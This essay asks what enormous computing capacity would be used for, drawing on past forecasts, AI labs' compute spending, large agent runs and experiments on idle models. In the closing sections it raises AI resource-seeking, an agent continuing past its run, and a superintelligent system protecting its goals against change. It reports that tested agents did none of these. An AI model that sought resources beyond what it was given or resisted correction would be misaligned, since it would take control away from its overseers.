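For several years, Bitcoin mining was one of the largest single uses of computing, and nobody in 1950 could have described it. AI has grown quickly since early 2025 and has probably overtaken it. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that passes a test, and the winner receives new coins. When more machines join, the network makes the test harder, so the extra machines produce no extra coins. Each miner still has a reason to buy more machines, because a miner with a larger share of the machines wins a larger share of the coins.

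A forecaster in 1950 could have predicted that some rivalry would use up large amounts of computing for no overall gain, though not Bitcoin specifically. This example is the strongest historical support for considering competition between owners as well as what each owner wants.

One use of computing power can also make another possible. Companies developed graphics chips largely for video games, and in 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the current AI boom. A forecaster who dismissed games as trivial would have missed where the hardware for AI was coming from.

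### Whether capacity was easier to forecast than use

The best-known forecast of capacity is by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years and reach about 65,000. Engineers came within about a factor of two of that number. He also correctly predicted uses for the chips, including home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment.

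Moore forecast both capacity and use well, while Berkeley forecast uses better than hardware, so these cases don't support a simple rule that only capacity is predictable. The forecasters were worst at predicting amounts. Hartree misjudged how many computers Britain would need by a factor of millions, and the makers of timesharing systems could not agree on timesharing's share of the market. Even those who forecast uses well did not foresee that video would make up most internet traffic.

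This is a small sample of forecasts that people happened to remember, so it can't give a reliable success rate. It does suggest that a list of possible uses for a star-sized computer, such as simulated people, proofs and pleasure, may well include some of the real ones. It gives much less reason to trust a ranking of those uses by how much computing each will take, or to assume that the list is complete.

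### Where AI companies' compute goes

Present AI systems provide a second test, because some owners already have large amounts of computing power and must decide how to use it. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the R&D figure with those of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A final training run is the one that produces a released model.

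| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion this way in 2024, nearly two-thirds of its compute spending.

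The Chinese totals come from documents the two companies published before going public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the training runs from the size of each model, the price of renting chips and how fully the chips were used, so the shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training compute went into a single video generator, Hailuo 02, though that figure is especially uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the other two. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

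Companies that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, so they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

The balance may be shifting towards running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity rather than actual use. Some agents also do research, so running models is not always the same as serving users. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents about every month.

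At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the rest. Even for the leading companies, Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns is how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running models. It is not surprising that researchers struggle to predict what a billion times as many AI chips will do when so little is known about what most of them are doing today.

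OpenAI's spending fits the argument that owners will put computing into research while they expect large gains from it. If the argument is right, the share of computing used for research will fall when the gains do. If companies kept using most of their computing for experiments long after the experiments had stopped helping, that would be evidence against the argument.

### What people have set large teams of agents to do

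In 2026, AI companies began to run very large teams of agents on single problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent.

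In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, a combined total of a little over two years of work, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system did.

Genewein and colleagues list other large or expensive runs:

- AI systems wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with versions that a computer can check.
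- They proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be.
- They found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips.
- They proposed new uses for existing drugs and tested the hypotheses against each other.
- They found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system, and drafted repairs.

Mathematics takes up a large part of this list, but that is weak evidence that AI systems will devote a star's worth of computing power to proofs. People chose the problems, often because a computer can check the answers and because solving a famous one brings prestige. The examples were also chosen to be impressive, to show what cheap AI might do. A representative sample of what agents did in 2026 would probably include a lot of routine programming.

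People disagree even about how much humans guided the AI systems. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the enzyme finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

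The runs also used very little computation compared with what a star-sized computer could do. If each of the 10,000 agents used one H100 chip, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the whole run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A computer that ran today's chips on the Sun's output would do that in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second, so its owner would need more than a million billion problems of the same size to use it fully for one second.

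### Models without a task

Researchers have also watched what AI models do when nobody gives them a problem. These observations bear more directly on what a superintelligent system would choose to do, although today's models are far less capable and much of their behaviour probably comes from their training.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing tests of the model, Anthropic reported letting two copies talk to each other after telling them something like "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other and began using spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty space to represent silence.

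Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The researcher who set up the conversations recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that nearly all of them followed the same path. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some that gave the model a harmful task.

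When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage, so the behaviour depended partly on the lack of an exit. Anyone who extrapolated from these conversations in 2025 without accounting for this might have predicted that a star's worth of computers would exchange thanks and spirals.

Another experiment in the same system card gives further reason to doubt that the conversations reflect a settled preference. Anthropic repeatedly offered Claude a choice between two tasks. Claude avoided harmful tasks and somewhat favoured easy tasks and those that left it free to choose, but it showed no consistent preference for any subject. If it strongly wanted to discuss consciousness, it might have chosen tasks on that subject more consistently.

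The habit also changed in a later model. According to *Section 7*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, uncertainty was the main theme in 50% of free conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview. In 55%, the copies ended by coherently discussing the conversation itself, without collapsing into emojis or bliss.

### Agents with a memory and nothing to do

A conversation encourages a model to talk, so a better test lets it do other things. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each. Each agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and after each cycle the program restarted the agent with its notes and history.

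Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | Designing an algorithm based on ant colonies |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Trying to predict its own next action |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Comparing its identity to jazz improvisation |

All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects. In one, o3 designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code, which it could not run. All three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. xAI's Grok 4 was the only model to appear in every group.

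The consistency is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the models to produce nearly the same output each time they received the same input. Three runs of one model are therefore closer to one observation than to three. The instructions also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which discouraged it from doing nothing. In one run, the operator told the agent that the purpose was to see what emerged when it could investigate whatever interested it, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

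No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its run ended. But the agents had no large goal that more computing would have served, and they could get more computing only by asking the operator. Szeider's results are therefore weak evidence against the argument that systems with almost any goal will seek resources, and we can infer little from them about a system with a demanding goal and a budget.

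Asking the models about themselves would not help much. Szeider had all six models rate the 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience to full human-level experience. Some histories scored anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated them. GPT-5 gave its own histories 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own 8.3. Szeider attributes the behaviour to training on human writing, not to self-awareness.

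### How much training and instructions change

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's beliefs about the world. They also let copies of six of the models talk to each other for 60 messages, and several models reached the "spiritual bliss" state. So the pattern is not unique to Claude, although models from different companies learn from much of the same writing.

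To find out where the beliefs came from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one before and one after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, while the trained version gave significantly lower scores on all three. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care also shifted the models' answers on more than half of the positions in a second questionnaire.

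These experiments show that training can give systems consistent habits that their developers did not plan. This supports the part of the forecasting method that sets aside some probability for uses nobody has listed. The experiments give little support to predictions about which habits will last, because a new model, a paragraph of instructions or a way to end the conversation can change them. A superintelligent system's habits might be harder to change, especially if it tried to protect its goals, but nobody has tested such a system.

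A more useful experiment would give idle agents a small budget of computing time, let them save it, use it, trade it or buy more, and run them for months instead of ten cycles. Researchers could repeat this with models that had different training and with instructions that did not mention exploration. If agents with very different habits all began by buying more computing time, that would be the first direct evidence that AI systems seek computing power without being told to. If they used the budget in ways that reflected their training, forecasters would have more reason to study how companies train their models.
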